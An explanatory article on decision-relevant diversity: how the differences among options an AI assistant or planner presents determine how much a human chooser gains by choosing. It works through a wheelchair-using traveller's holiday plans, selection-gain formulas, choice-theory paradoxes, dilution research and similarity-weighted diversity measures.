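# Decision-relevant diversity: variation among options along dimensions the chooser cares about

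## What makes a difference between options matter to the chooser?

Decision-relevant diversity is variation among options that matters to the person choosing between them. The term applies when one party searches and another selects, as when an AI system or a planning program searches many possibilities and presents a few, and a person picks one. How much influence that person has then depends on how the presented options differ. Most of the concepts come from economists, planners and philosophers of freedom, who encountered the problem well before AI assistants existed.

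Suppose a traveller who uses a wheelchair and has £1,200 to spend asks an AI assistant to plan a week away. The assistant offers eight plans, which differ in their setting (a lake, a vineyard, an old harbour), the order of activities and the style in which they are written. But every plan costs between £1,150 and £1,170, and every hotel has a similar step at the entrance. However carefully she chooses, the cost and access will be about the same as if she had picked a plan at random.

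The traveller is the *chooser* here, though a committee or an electorate can also be one. The assistant is the *generator*, and the eight plans are the *option set*. An *axis*, or dimension, is any respect in which options can differ, such as price, step-free access, scenery or tone. *Utility* is a number for how much the chooser values an option overall, higher for options she prefers. We needn't assume that she has such numbers in mind. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, study how an algorithm should compile a short list for a human decision-maker, and they assume only that people can compare the listed items and pick the one they like best.

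*Variance* measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. The eight plans vary a great deal in scenery, but the variance of their utility to this traveller is close to zero. *Correlation* measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the axes she cares about can be correlated. If every cheap plan has stairs and every step-free plan is expensive, the plans vary on both of her concerns, but none is both cheap and step-free. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests what language models infer from people's choices, pairs options in a similar way. One option combines a value with a superficial preference, and the other combines the rival value with the rival preference, so a user's choice alone doesn't show whether the value or the preference motivated it.

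The other place to look for a difference is between the chooser's valuations of two options. Someone who knows nothing about the traveller's tastes can still guess that if she likes a week at one lake, she will like a week at a neighbouring lake. She will probably like both or neither, so the second lake adds little to the list.

### How an option set can fail

The most obvious failure is repetition. The assistant might, for example, describe one hotel in eight different ways. In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, a philosophical paper on how to compare people's freedom, Garnett (2016) imagines one fridge holding fifty identical cans of Coke and another holding five hundred. The second offers ten times as many choices, but any preference for it is tiny. Even these cans are only near-duplicates, since each stands in a different spot.

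A set can also contain real differences to which the chooser is indifferent. The lake and the harbour are different places, and many people would care which one they got, but this traveller doesn't. Garnett's example is a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but offers couples a wide choice of fonts and layouts for the marriage licence. These options differ, but a same-sex couple gains nothing from any of them. This is *surface diversity*, which is variation in wording, form or other directly observable features, whether or not it matters to anyone. Software can detect near-duplicates by comparing the options, but it can't detect indifference that way because the plans contain no record of what the traveller cares about.

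Li and Zhu point out that two plans may be far apart on a generic measure of distance yet interchangeable to the person deciding, while two nearly identical plans may differ in some unrecorded respect that determines the choice. In one of their settings, the drawing of police patrol districts, a map that balances the workload perfectly can still fail because it cuts through an established neighbourhood. Moving one boundary by a few streets may make the map acceptable, though a program comparing the two maps would score them as nearly identical.

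Differences between options can matter even when every option is bad. Suppose the eight plans cost from £2,000 to £5,000, and the hotel entrances have from three to thirty steps. The traveller's choice now matters, because the £2,000 plan would hurt her much less than the £5,000 one, but she should still stay at home. If she is free to do that, she has lost only some time. Many choosers cannot reject every option, though; a police department, for example, has to adopt some map. A chooser can therefore do much better than a random draw from such a list and still end up badly off.

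The extreme case is Joseph Raz's example of the man in the pit, who fell in by bad luck and has only trivial options there. *Autonomy and Options*, a philosophical paper on what range of choice is best for a person, uses the example to argue against the maxim that more is better. According to the paper, even if we could combine the number and variety of someone's options into a single score, a set with a higher score may serve the person worse, because the score leaves out the quality of the options.

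A set of near-duplicates needs more spread, but a set of uniformly bad plans needs a better search. Spreading the bad plans out further may make the set worse. Li and Zhu warn that indiscriminate dispersion can reduce performance without creating any distinction the decision-maker values. An option set can also have plenty of decision-relevant diversity and still be useless, because this diversity is only one of several things that make a set good.

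### Relevant by which standard?

So far "what the traveller cares about" has meant what she told the assistant, namely cost and access. Stated preferences are the easiest standard to apply, because she can check the list against her own words, but they are incomplete. Li and Zhu draw on older psychological research in which people struggled to articulate or quantify their preferences but made more reliable judgements when comparing concrete alternatives. For example, the traveller may read in plan five that the hotel is an hour from the nearest hospital and realise that this matters to her, though she had never mentioned hospitals. Considerations like this, which affect the choice but are absent from the generator's objective, are *unmodelled criteria*.

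What she would prefer on reflection can therefore add dimensions to her stated list, and it can also remove some. *Autonomy and Options* discusses what it calls enticing options, which people tend to take up once they are available, even when they would have wished beforehand to avoid them. The sirens' song is the extreme case, from myth. A milder one would be a casino resort that offers the first night free. Adding the resort to a traveller's options may well change what she picks, so the difference affects her choice, yet by her own considered standard the casino is a reason to avoid the place. A planner still isn't justified in removing every tempting option. The same paper holds that we also have an interest in revising our plans when we meet new ways of living, and some of those will entice us. It is hard to tell whether someone has given in to a temptation or discovered something she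 values, and it seems impossible from a single choice.

A third standard is what happens on the holiday. Daniel McFadden, an economist whose models of travel choice became standard tools in transport planning, observed in ACCESS Magazine that people are more sensitive to out-of-pocket costs, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the depreciation of their car. People choose based on what they perceive, and they overlook some attributes. Two plans at £1,160 may differ by £300 once the traveller has paid for taxis. Two hotels may both advertise an accessible room, but one may have a bathroom door too narrow for her wheelchair. That difference will matter to her on the first evening, even though she was indifferent between the hotels when she chose.

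A difference can meet any one or two of the three standards and fail the rest, which makes it hard to settle on a single definition. *Autonomy and Options* uses two of the standards, separately assessing how well a set of options serves the person's own outlook, now and in the near future, and how good the options really are. The second assessment assumes that some things are good for people whatever they think of them, which many philosophers deny. That dispute doesn't have to be settled in the case of the bathroom door, because the traveller would care about its width if she knew it.

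A workable definition of decision-relevant diversity is variation among options that changes how the chooser values them, or would do so under preferences she may plausibly have. The second half of the definition covers the hospital, and it also covers the door once we include what she would want if she knew the facts. Without the word "plausibly", almost any difference would count, since someone may care even about the colour of a hotel's shutters. Someone therefore has to judge which preferences are plausible, and the definition does not specify who.

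### Why the number of options is a poor guide

All of this matters more when the chooser can't look at every possibility herself. Li and Zhu note that she can't in routing, scheduling or the design of a large system. She sees a small portfolio instead, and although she makes the final decision, she can choose only from the options in it.

The length of that list doesn't measure how much control the traveller has. Offering several options does seem to leave the decision with people, and *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that an AI should set several options side by side, lay out the consequences of each, and leave the final choice to human beings and their institutions. But people keep the formal right to choose even when the options are nearly the same. The traveller has full authority over her eight plans however similar they are, and she would have the same authority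 over eighty.

Menus and ballots raise the same difficulty without any AI. *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, a December 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Tantum Collins on Schneier on Security, describes them as channels that lose information, because diners and voters with complex wishes must choose from a few standard options. Schneier and Collins hope that AI could offer each person a list made for them. Whether that helps depends on how the options in the new list differ. For example, a hundred dishes are no use to a diner with a peanut allergy if they all contain peanuts.

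Choice theory, the part of economics and psychology that models how people select from a menu, has a standard example of how counting options can mislead. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple model in which each option has a weight and people choose it in proportion to that weight. The odds between any two options therefore stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, half of a town's commuters drive and half ride a red bus, and then the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. If the two buses have equal weight, the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, which means one commuter in six stops driving. More plausibly, half would still drive and the bus riders would split between red and blue.

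*The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) reverses the example by removing a bus. A traveller takes the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The buses leave at the same moment, give the same service and are nearly always empty. When the blue bus stops running, the model predicts that she will drive two days out of three, although the red bus still leaves on time with plenty of seats. In Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit*, utility in the example depends only on travel time, so colour has no effect on it. The paradox comes instead from the assumption, which the slides later relax, that unmeasured influences on choice are independent from one option to the next, even though two buses that differ only in paint share nearly all of those influences.

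The economist Gérard Debreu first made this objection in 1960, using music instead of buses (a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, and the Eighth again under another conductor). McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, used a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, and his version best explains what goes wrong. People choose between the pony and a bicycle according to their taste for animals or machines. Anyone who definitely prefers the pony to the first bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the second as well, so the second bicycle takes its riders almost entirely from the first. In the terms introduced above, people's valuations of the two bicycles are highly correlated. The example is still used to test new theories, and *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) cites avoiding the paradox as an advantage of its model.

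One common repair is to model the choice in two stages. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) analyses a family of models in which a person first chooses among groups, such as modes of transport, and then picks an item from the chosen group. The street with a car, a red bus and a blue bus then offers close to two options. This discounted figure is the *effective number of options*, which can be calculated in several ways described later.

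The repair works only if the options are grouped correctly, and the correct grouping depends on who is choosing. If the red bus has a ramp and the blue one has steps, most commuters will still see them as one option, but the traveller from the holiday example can board only the red one. Likewise, Debreu's two performances of the Eighth would be very different options for a listener who wants to hear different conductors. Garnett points out that a person who may become a pitcher or a poet seems freer than one who may become a pitcher or a shortstop, but only because we sort careers by what people do in them. If we sorted them by first letter, pitcher and poet would be grouped together and shortstop would be separate. Judgements of similarity depend on practical interests, and so does every way of sorting human options.

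Garnett argues that if every judgement of variety favours some view of what matters, a state that aims to be neutral between its citizens' values has reason to give the number of options some independent weight. The economist Robert Sugden objects that even counting requires a prior way of dividing the world into options, so no measure of opportunity is neutral. Garnett replies that our reasons for valuing opportunity can tell us which division to use.

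That reply seems right for the holiday list, and it weakens the case for counting options there. The traveller wants several plans so that she can find one she can afford and get into, and that purpose already determines which differences to look for. A long and varied list of options may be the best protection a state can offer millions of citizens who disagree with one another, but the assistant has only one traveller and can ask her what she wants. Offering many options still has some value as a hedge when the generator has little idea what the chooser wants, though eighty plans based on the same wrong idea of variety would be a poor hedge.

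## How much does a chooser gain by picking from several options?

The traveller's eight plans cost between £1,150 and £1,170. If she cares only about price, she takes the £1,150 plan and pays about £10 less than she would, on average, for a plan picked at random. If the plans ran from £1,000 to £1,320 with the same average price, choosing the cheapest would save her about £160.

Her saving is an example of *selection gain*, which is the expected value of the option the chooser picks minus the expected value of an option drawn at random from the same generator.

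### The formula

Suppose the generator produces $k$ options independently, and their utility to the chooser follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which puts it in the same units as utility. We can write the utility of option $i$ as $U_i = \mu + \sigma Z_i$, where each $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The option with the highest $Z_i$ also has the highest utility. A chooser who always recognises the best option therefore gets $\mu$ plus $\sigma$ times the expected maximum of $k$ standard normals, while a random draw gets her $\mu$ on average. The difference is the selection gain:

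$$G = \sigma e_k, \qquad e_k = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_k)].$$

For two options we can find $e_k$ by hand. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two standard normals has mean zero, and the expected distance between them is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, so $e_2 = 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. Numerical integration gives 1.03 for four options, 1.42 for eight and 1.54 for ten. After that $e_k$ grows slowly, reaching 2.51 for a hundred options and 3.24 for a thousand. But the gain is proportional to $\sigma$, so doubling the spread of utility doubles the gain for any number of options.

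The formula assumes a normal distribution, which doesn't fit some of the things people care about most. For example, a hotel entrance either admits the traveller's wheelchair or it doesn't. If one hotel in ten is step-free and the assistant ignores access, a random plan suits her 10% of the time. Eight independent plans include at least one suitable hotel with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, about 57%, so choosing adds 47 percentage points. The normal formula with the same standard deviation (0.3) gives a similar gain of 43 points. With only two plans, the formula gives 17 points, but the correct gain is 9.

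Independence is the more fragile assumption. If all eight hotels belong to one chain that builds the same entrance everywhere, either all of them suit her or none do, and choosing adds nothing. To allow for this, let every pair of options have the same correlation $\rho$ in utility, and split each option's utility into a part that all the options share and a part of its own:

$$U_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right).$$

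The shared part $Z_0$ raises or lowers the whole list together. It adds as much to a random option as to the best one, so it cancels when we subtract, leaving

$$G = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_k.$$

Eight options with a pairwise correlation of 0.9 give a gain of $0.45\sigma$, less than the $0.56\sigma$ from two independent options. This quantifies the objection to counting the red bus and the blue bus separately. Using a single $\rho$ for every pair is crude. A Gaussian process, used later for hidden criteria, lets each pair have its own correlation.

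The formula also holds when $\rho$ is negative, meaning that a good option tends to come with bad ones. But the lowest correlation eight options can all share is $-1/7$, where the gain is only about 7% higher than with independent options. Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing positive correlation.

### Axes that carry no weight

So far $\sigma$ has been the spread of utility, which the generator can't observe directly. What it can observe are the axes: price, steps, scenery, tone. The simplest way to connect them is to treat utility as a weighted sum, $U = \sum_j w_j X_j$, where $X_j$ is an option's position on axis $j$ and $w_j$ is how much the chooser cares about a unit of it. If the axes are uncorrelated with one another and axis $j$ has standard deviation $\sigma_j$, then

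$$\sigma^2 = \sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2.$$

An axis contributes nothing to this sum if the chooser doesn't care about it ($w_j = 0$) or if the generator holds it fixed ($\sigma_j = 0$).

A chooser might have two sets of eight plans, with the plans in each set varying along two uncorrelated, normally distributed axes. She ignores one axis and gives the other a weight of 1.

- In set A the standard deviation is 10 on the ignored axis and 1 on the valued axis.
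- In set B it is 1 on the ignored axis and 3 on the valued axis.

Set A has a total variance of $100 + 1 = 101$, and set B has $1 + 9 = 10$, so a program that scored variety by adding up variance would rate A about ten times as diverse. But the selection gain from A is $1.42 \times 1 = 1.42$, a third of the gain from B, which is $1.42 \times 3 = 4.27$ (using the unrounded value of $e_8$).

Producing more plans is a poor way to make up the difference. Choosing between two plans from B's generator gives a gain of 1.69, more than choosing among eight from A's. To match eight of B's plans, A's generator would have to produce tens of thousands of plans, and the chooser would have to examine them all.

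Correlation between axes complicates this slightly. Suppose harbour hotels tend to have level entrances and hilltop hotels tend to have stairs. A generator that spreads its plans across harbours and hills will then also vary access, so the traveller gains even if she doesn't care about the view. Setting still has zero weight, because her whole gain comes from the variance in access. Spreading plans across settings wouldn't help her in a town where the harbour hotels also had stairs.

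### Bits conveyed and value gained

Another way to measure a choice is by the information it conveys. Naming one of eight options conveys up to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and the full 3 when an observer thought all eight equally likely beforehand. Even if we measure steering in bits, this figure overstates how much the person steered the result.

To see how far choosing shifts the result, rank everything the generator might produce by the chooser's own preference, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of $k$ draws has density $k u^{k-1}$ at position $u$, which piles up near the top. The standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and here it is

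$$D = \ln k + (k-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k},$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/k$ under the new density. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For eight options $D$ is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. The other 1.26 of the 3 bits describe the seven rejected plans: an observer who sees the choice learns that each of them is worse than the winner. The figure for $D$ is also a maximum, which the chooser reaches only if she always picks the best option and no two options tie.

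The figures of 3 bits and 1.20 nats don't depend on how much the options differ in value. They are the same for sets A and B, although the gain from B is three times as large. A chooser who cares about none of the differences among eight options can roll an eight-sided die and announce the result, which conveys 3 bits but gains her nothing. Someone choosing between two medical treatments conveys at most one bit and may gain years of life.

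The limit on the gain depends on both the information in the choice, $D$, and the spread of utility, $\sigma$. For normally distributed utility, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. With eight options this bound is $1.55\sigma$, a little above the $1.42\sigma$ gained by picking the best. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, so is the bound, however many bits the chooser can send.

### When the chooser misjudges

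All of this assumed that she can tell which option is best. In practice she picks the option that looks best, and looks are only partly reliable. Let $J$ be her judged value of an option and $r$ the correlation between judged and true value across the options the generator produces. If the two are jointly normal, an option that she judges to be one standard deviation above average is, on average, $r$ standard deviations above average in truth. The option she picks is $e_k$ standard deviations above average in her judgement, so

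$$G = r\,\sigma\,e_k.$$

A chooser with $r = 0.5$ gets half the gain. At $r = 0$ she does no better than picking at random, and if $r$ is negative, as it may be for someone choosing among tempting casinos, she does worse.

The spread of the options also affects $r$. Suppose her judgement is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation 1. In set A the error is as large as the real differences, so $r$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, and the gain falls from 1.42 to 1.01. In set B the real differences are three times as large as the error, so $r$ is 0.95 and the gain falls only from 4.27 to 4.05. When the options differ little in value, the chooser therefore has less to gain from choosing well and also finds it harder to do so.

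Plant and animal breeders have used the same arithmetic for most of a century. A farmer who wants heavier wheat sows seed only from the heaviest plants in the field. The *breeder's equation* predicts the result as

$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $S$ is how much heavier the selected plants are than the field average, and $R$ is how much heavier the next generation will be. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation in weight that comes from the genetic differences parents reliably pass on. Some plants were heavy only because they grew in a sunny corner, and their offspring won't inherit that extra weight.

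Judged value corresponds to the weight on the farmer's scale, true value to the inherited part of that weight, and $r^2$ to heritability. The traveller judges her pick from set A to be 2.01 units better than average, but half of that is her own error, so the real gain is 1.01 units. She judges her pick from set B to be 4.50 units better than average, and it is actually 4.05 units better. The analogy is imperfect because the farmer has to wait for offspring, while the traveller just takes the plan. The analogy is closer if the assistant then produces new plans that resemble the one she picked.

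The *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970, is more general and needs no bell curves. It gives the change in the average of some trait $z$ when individuals leave different numbers of offspring $w$:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}.$$

The covariance measures selection, and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The remaining part measures any change in the trait between parent and offspring. To apply the equation to a list of $k$ options, we replace $w$ with $p$, the probability that the chooser picks each option, and $z$ with $u$, its value to her. The average of $p$ is $1/k$, so if the options keep their value after she picks, her expected gain over a random pick is $k\,\mathrm{Cov}(p, u)$.

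A traveller has four plans to choose from, worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 to her, an average of 5. She picks the best one 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Her expected value is 6.8, so she gains 1.8, which is four times the covariance between a plan's value and its chance of being picked. The covariance would be zero if the plans were all worth 5, however she chose, or if she picked each plan a quarter of the time. The equation's term for changes after selection covers cases such as hotels raising their prices once she has booked, which would lose her some of what she gained by choosing.

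### Can irrelevant variation do harm?

In the formula, variation on an axis the chooser ignores doesn't reduce her gain, but people may not ignore it completely. Suppose scenery makes no difference to how the traveller's week turns out, but vivid descriptions sway her a little, adding a tenth of each plan's scenery score to her judgement of that plan. The resulting error has a standard deviation of 1 in set A, where scenery has a standard deviation of 10, and only 0.1 in set B.

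| How she judges the eight plans | Gain from set A | Gain from set B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without error | 1.42 | 4.27 |
| With a random error of standard deviation 1 | 1.01 | 4.05 |
| With a tenth of the ignored axis mixed in | 1.01 | 4.27 |

So a small mistake about what matters can lead to a much worse choice if the options vary widely in that respect. *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making* (Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu, 2020) reviews cases in which employers respond to facts that don't predict performance, such as a candidate's weight or tattoos. In one experiment it cites, people rated a female candidate for a technology job as less skilled than a male one and were less willing to hire her. The paper describes good judgement as relying on valid cues and ignoring invalid ones, and both habits raise $r$ in the formula.

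Irrelevant details might also do harm without pushing the judgement in any particular direction. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) demonstrated the *dilution effect*: people make less extreme predictions when they receive useless information along with useful information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe how people in those experiments drew strong conclusions about a student's grades from whether he studied 3 or 31 hours a week, then moderated them when they learned, for example, how many plants he kept.

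Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied. Others also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades. The researchers told participants to predict an average of 3.0 if they had nothing useful to go on. Predictions were 0.575 grade points away from 3.0 among participants who knew only the hours, and 0.315 away among those who also had the extra details.

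Another group expected to explain their impressions afterwards in a taped interview, and their drop was much steeper, from 0.62 to 0.11. When the extra details were relevant and pointed the same way as the hours, this group made more extreme predictions than the others, so caution alone doesn't explain the drop. They seem to have tried harder to find meaning in whatever details they had. One participant took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and another thought his occasional sport showed energy that would help him academically. A committee that has to defend its choice in public may be in a similar position.

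The effect of dilution on choices is less clear. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that most of this research concerns judgements, but argue that it extends to decisions because people have to evaluate options before they choose. However, if useless details pulled the traveller's opinions of all eight plans towards the average by the same proportion, she would still rank them in the same order and pick the same one.

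Dilution would hurt her if it shrank the differences she sees between plans but not her other errors. For instance, if those errors were originally as large as the real differences in value, and dilution shrank the differences by as much as it did for the students who expected no interview, $r$ would fall from 0.71 to 0.48 and she would lose about a third of her gain. Dilution would also hurt her if some plans were padded more than others, since a padded excellent plan might then look worse than a plainly described good one. Tetlock and Boettger's participants each judged one Robert, so we can't learn from their results how often either problem arises in a list.

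There is also some doubt about the basic effect. Dalal and colleagues called it robust in 2020, but Highhouse, Freier and colleagues found no evidence of it in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (2022). They registered their plan in advance, had 796 participants predict grades and varied the details that people saw. Tetlock and Boettger's comparison among students who expected no interview rested on 40 people. The larger study deserves much more weight for grade predictions, although it did not test the effect of having to justify oneself.

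Earlier work suggests why results might differ. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue from two experiments that useless details affect predictions by changing how well a person fits a stereotype. The details about plants and tennis make Robert less like the typical idle student, but details that suit the stereotype could make predictions more extreme. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* found dilution in judgements of a product and attributed part of it to people's assumption, normal in conversation, that whatever they are told is relevant. On that account, a traveller might reasonably think an assistant wouldn't describe the vineyard at such length unless it mattered.

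Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, found the dilution effect with simple perceptual stimuli too, but concluded that it didn't come from combining the evidence wrongly. McHugh and Igou (2025), in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, reported that irrelevant information influences judgements of moral character. Dilution therefore probably occurs in some settings, but we can't apply a single discount to every list with irrelevant details.

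### When relevant differences are hard to compare

The research on shopping concerns a different problem, in which the differences do matter to people but are hard to weigh against each other. Gourville and Soman (2005), in *Overchoice and assortment type*, studied whether a brand gains customers by offering more versions of a product. They call a range *alignable* if its versions differ along one dimension and more of one thing can make up for less of another, as with holiday plans that differ only in length and price. In a *nonalignable* range, each version has something the others lack, such as a pool, a taxi from the station or a kitchen.

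A chooser with perfect judgement and unlimited patience can't lose from extra options, because she can always take the one she would have taken anyway. But *The impacts of assortment size and assortment type on perceived assortment variety* (Huaman-Ramirez and Mejia, 2020) reports that, in earlier work, the share of people choosing from a nonalignable range fell from 53% to 40% as it grew from one product to five. Gourville and Soman traced the effect to mental overload in one study and to the anticipation of regret in another. According to *Overchoice and Assortment Type*, simplifying the presentation or letting people reverse their choice reduced or removed the effect. In two later experiments with a virtual car configurator, *Consumer decision making and variety of offerings* also found that alignability determined how people responded to more variety.

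These experiments measured what people bought, not how well they chose. Someone who switched to a rival brand to avoid a difficult comparison may have ended up with an equally good product. Still, if options that differ on several valued dimensions are harder to judge, a generator that raises $\sigma$ may also lower $r$. In the worked example, even if the traveller judged set A perfectly, she would gain more from set B unless her $r$ for it fell below a third.

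People's impressions of variety don't help much in telling such sets apart. Huaman-Ramirez and Mejia showed 83 students a range of coffee pods, labelled for some by intensity, from 1 to 12, and for others by flavour, with words such as "delicate", "subtle" and "strong". Each number matched one word, so intensity 1 was "light" and intensity 2 was "delicate". On a seven-point scale, students rated the variety of the range at 4.42 with words and 3.57 with numbers. Their ratings were almost the same for four pods (3.98) as for twelve (4.05), even though they could see that the range of twelve was larger.

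## How can diversity be weighted by its bearing on outcomes?

People's impressions of variety are too imprecise for a program that assembles varied lists, so such programs usually measure how far apart the options are.

For text, the calculation often starts with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places each text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. The most common score is the *mean pairwise distance*, the average distance over all pairs of points. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside 20 other measures. They built series of five datasets, varying only one property in each series: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how different the categories were from one another. They checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. Several measures beat mean pairwise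 distance on all three tests.

One fault of mean pairwise distance is that it can score a list of repeated options above a list of distinct ones. Suppose eight hotels differ only in how lively they are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If four hotels are at 0 and four are at 1, the mean pairwise distance is 0.57. If the eight are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, it is 0.43.

Ecologists have long preferred to measure diversity by *entropy*. If a share $p_i$ of the options belongs to category $i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and $e^H$ is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. Entropy does not depend on how different the categories are, so, as Bervoets and Gravel (2006) point out in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, a world divided equally between two species of fly has the same entropy as one divided equally between chimpanzees and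 seahorses.

Entropy can also fall when the list grows. A list with one lake holiday and one harbour holiday has an $e^H$ of 2. If the assistant adds six more lake holidays, $e^H$ drops to 1.46 because the list is now lopsided. The lower value may be appropriate for an ecosystem, where the balance between species can matter, but the traveller needs only one holiday and can still choose the harbour.

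### Counting options by how similar they are

In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures that take similarity into account. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, explain them with two meadows, one containing ten species of grass and the other ten very different plants. Most of us would call the second meadow more diverse, but entropy can't distinguish the two.

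The measures need a number $Z_{ij}$ for the similarity of each pair of options, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For each option we then calculate its average similarity to an option drawn at random from the list, $(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}p_j$. Leinster and Meckes call this the option's ordinariness. Diversity is one divided by the average ordinariness. With the plain average, called order 2, the formula is

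$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,Z_{ij}}.$$

The result is an effective number of options, and it always lies between 1 and the actual number.

Suppose an assistant offers four hotels: cheap and rustic, cheap and modern, expensive and rustic, expensive and modern. Each has a share of 1/4. If every difference counts in full, each hotel is similar only to itself, so the sum has four terms of 1/16 and $D = 4$. For a chooser who cares only about her budget, the two cheap hotels are identical and so are the two expensive ones, so the sum has eight terms of 1/16 and $D = 2$. Only $Z$ differs between the two calculations. As Leinster and Meckes note, the kind of similarity we use determines the kind of diversity we measure. $D$ measures genetic diversity if $Z$ records genetic similarity, and something close to decision-relevant diversity if $Z$ records which options the chooser considers interchangeable.

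If she cares a little about style, we might set the similarity of two hotels with the same budget and different styles at 0.8, which gives an effective number of 2.22. *The Vendi Score* (2022) uses a different formula for the same purpose. It applies entropy to the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix (numbers that describe how much independent variation it contains). This formula also gives 4 and 2 in the two extreme cases, but it gives 2.77 in this one, so an effective number is meaningful only alongside the formula used to calculate it.

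Ignoring similarity always gives a diversity figure at least as high as accounting for it, because resemblance can only make options more ordinary. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which adapts these measures to the places in AI-generated images, mistakenly states the reverse.

Order 2 still depends on how many options there are of each kind. For a car and two identical buses, one red and one blue, it gives 1.8 rather than 2, because two of the three options are buses. For the seven lakes and one harbour it gives 1.28. Other members of the family replace the plain average with a different kind of mean, and a parameter $q$ sets how much rare options count. At $q = 0$ a rare kind counts as much as a common one, so both lists score 2. This fits someone who reads the whole list and needs only one suitable plan, while order 2 is more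 appropriate for someone who looks at a couple of entries at random.

We can also measure a set of species by the highest diversity it could have in any proportions. Leinster and Meckes prove that the same proportions maximize diversity for every $q$, and that the maximum is the same for every $q$ too. With two very similar frog species and a newt species, the best mix is roughly a quarter of each frog and half newts. Adding a duplicate can't lower the maximum. For the car and the two buses, it is 2 if the buses count as identical, and only 2.05 if they have a similarity of 0.9.

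This calculation is useful only if the similarities are right. For the eight hotels that differed in liveliness, we might define similarity as one minus distance. Diversity of order 2 is then 2 for the two clusters and 1.6 for the evenly spaced hotels, which repeats the mistake of mean pairwise distance. If similarity falls faster, as $e^{-5d}$ at distance $d$, the evenly spaced hotels score 3.3 and the clusters stay at about 2. The rate of decline is an assumption about how much two hotels must differ before the chooser might like one and dislike the other. A *kernel* is a function that specifies how strongly we expect her valuations of two options to move together.

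Even with the right kernel, an effective number can be a poor guide to selection gain. Eight options whose values have a pairwise correlation of 0.9 count as only 1.10 options at order 2, which is close to having no choice. Yet their selection gain, calculated earlier, is about 80% of the gain from two independent options, because even small differences are useful when there are eight chances to find a good option. The effective number also leaves out $\sigma$, so eight quite different biros can score as high as eight quite different careers.

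### Two faults of weighted distance

A more direct approach is to build the chooser's concerns into the distance. If option $x$ scores $x_j$ on axis $j$ and a unit of that axis matters to her by $w_j$, the weighted distance between two options is

$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j - y_j)^2}.$$

Giving scenery a weight of zero would bring the diversity score of the traveller's eight plans close to zero. This corrects the worst error of generic distance, but the weighted measure can still go wrong in two ways.

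This measure of diversity doesn't reflect how good the options are. If every plan cost £2,000 more, the distances between them would stay the same. Leinster and Meckes make a similar point about their own measures, under which a well-mixed forest is just as diverse after half of it burns down. Some benchmarks for AI output account for quality by counting an answer only if it is useful as well as distinct.

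The other fault is less obvious because it affects options that differ on the axes she cares about. Suppose she wants savings and comfort, each measured in units worth one point to her. Three plans score (0, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 0). The outer two are 5.66 apart, yet each plan is worth 4 points, so she gains nothing by choosing among them. Two other plans score (1, 1) and (3, 3). They are only 2.83 apart, but one is worth 2 points and the other 6, so choosing the better plan gains her 2 points on average over a random pick.

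The distance formula squares each difference, which removes its sign, whereas in her utility a gain on one axis can offset a loss on another. The earlier formula for the variance of utility avoided this problem by assuming uncorrelated axes. With two correlated axes it becomes

$$\sigma^2 = w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2\,w_1 w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2),$$

and a strong negative covariance can bring the total down to zero. Real lists often look like this. Comfortable hotels charge more, and a search program that discards any plan that is worse on both counts will leave a list in which more comfort always means less saved.

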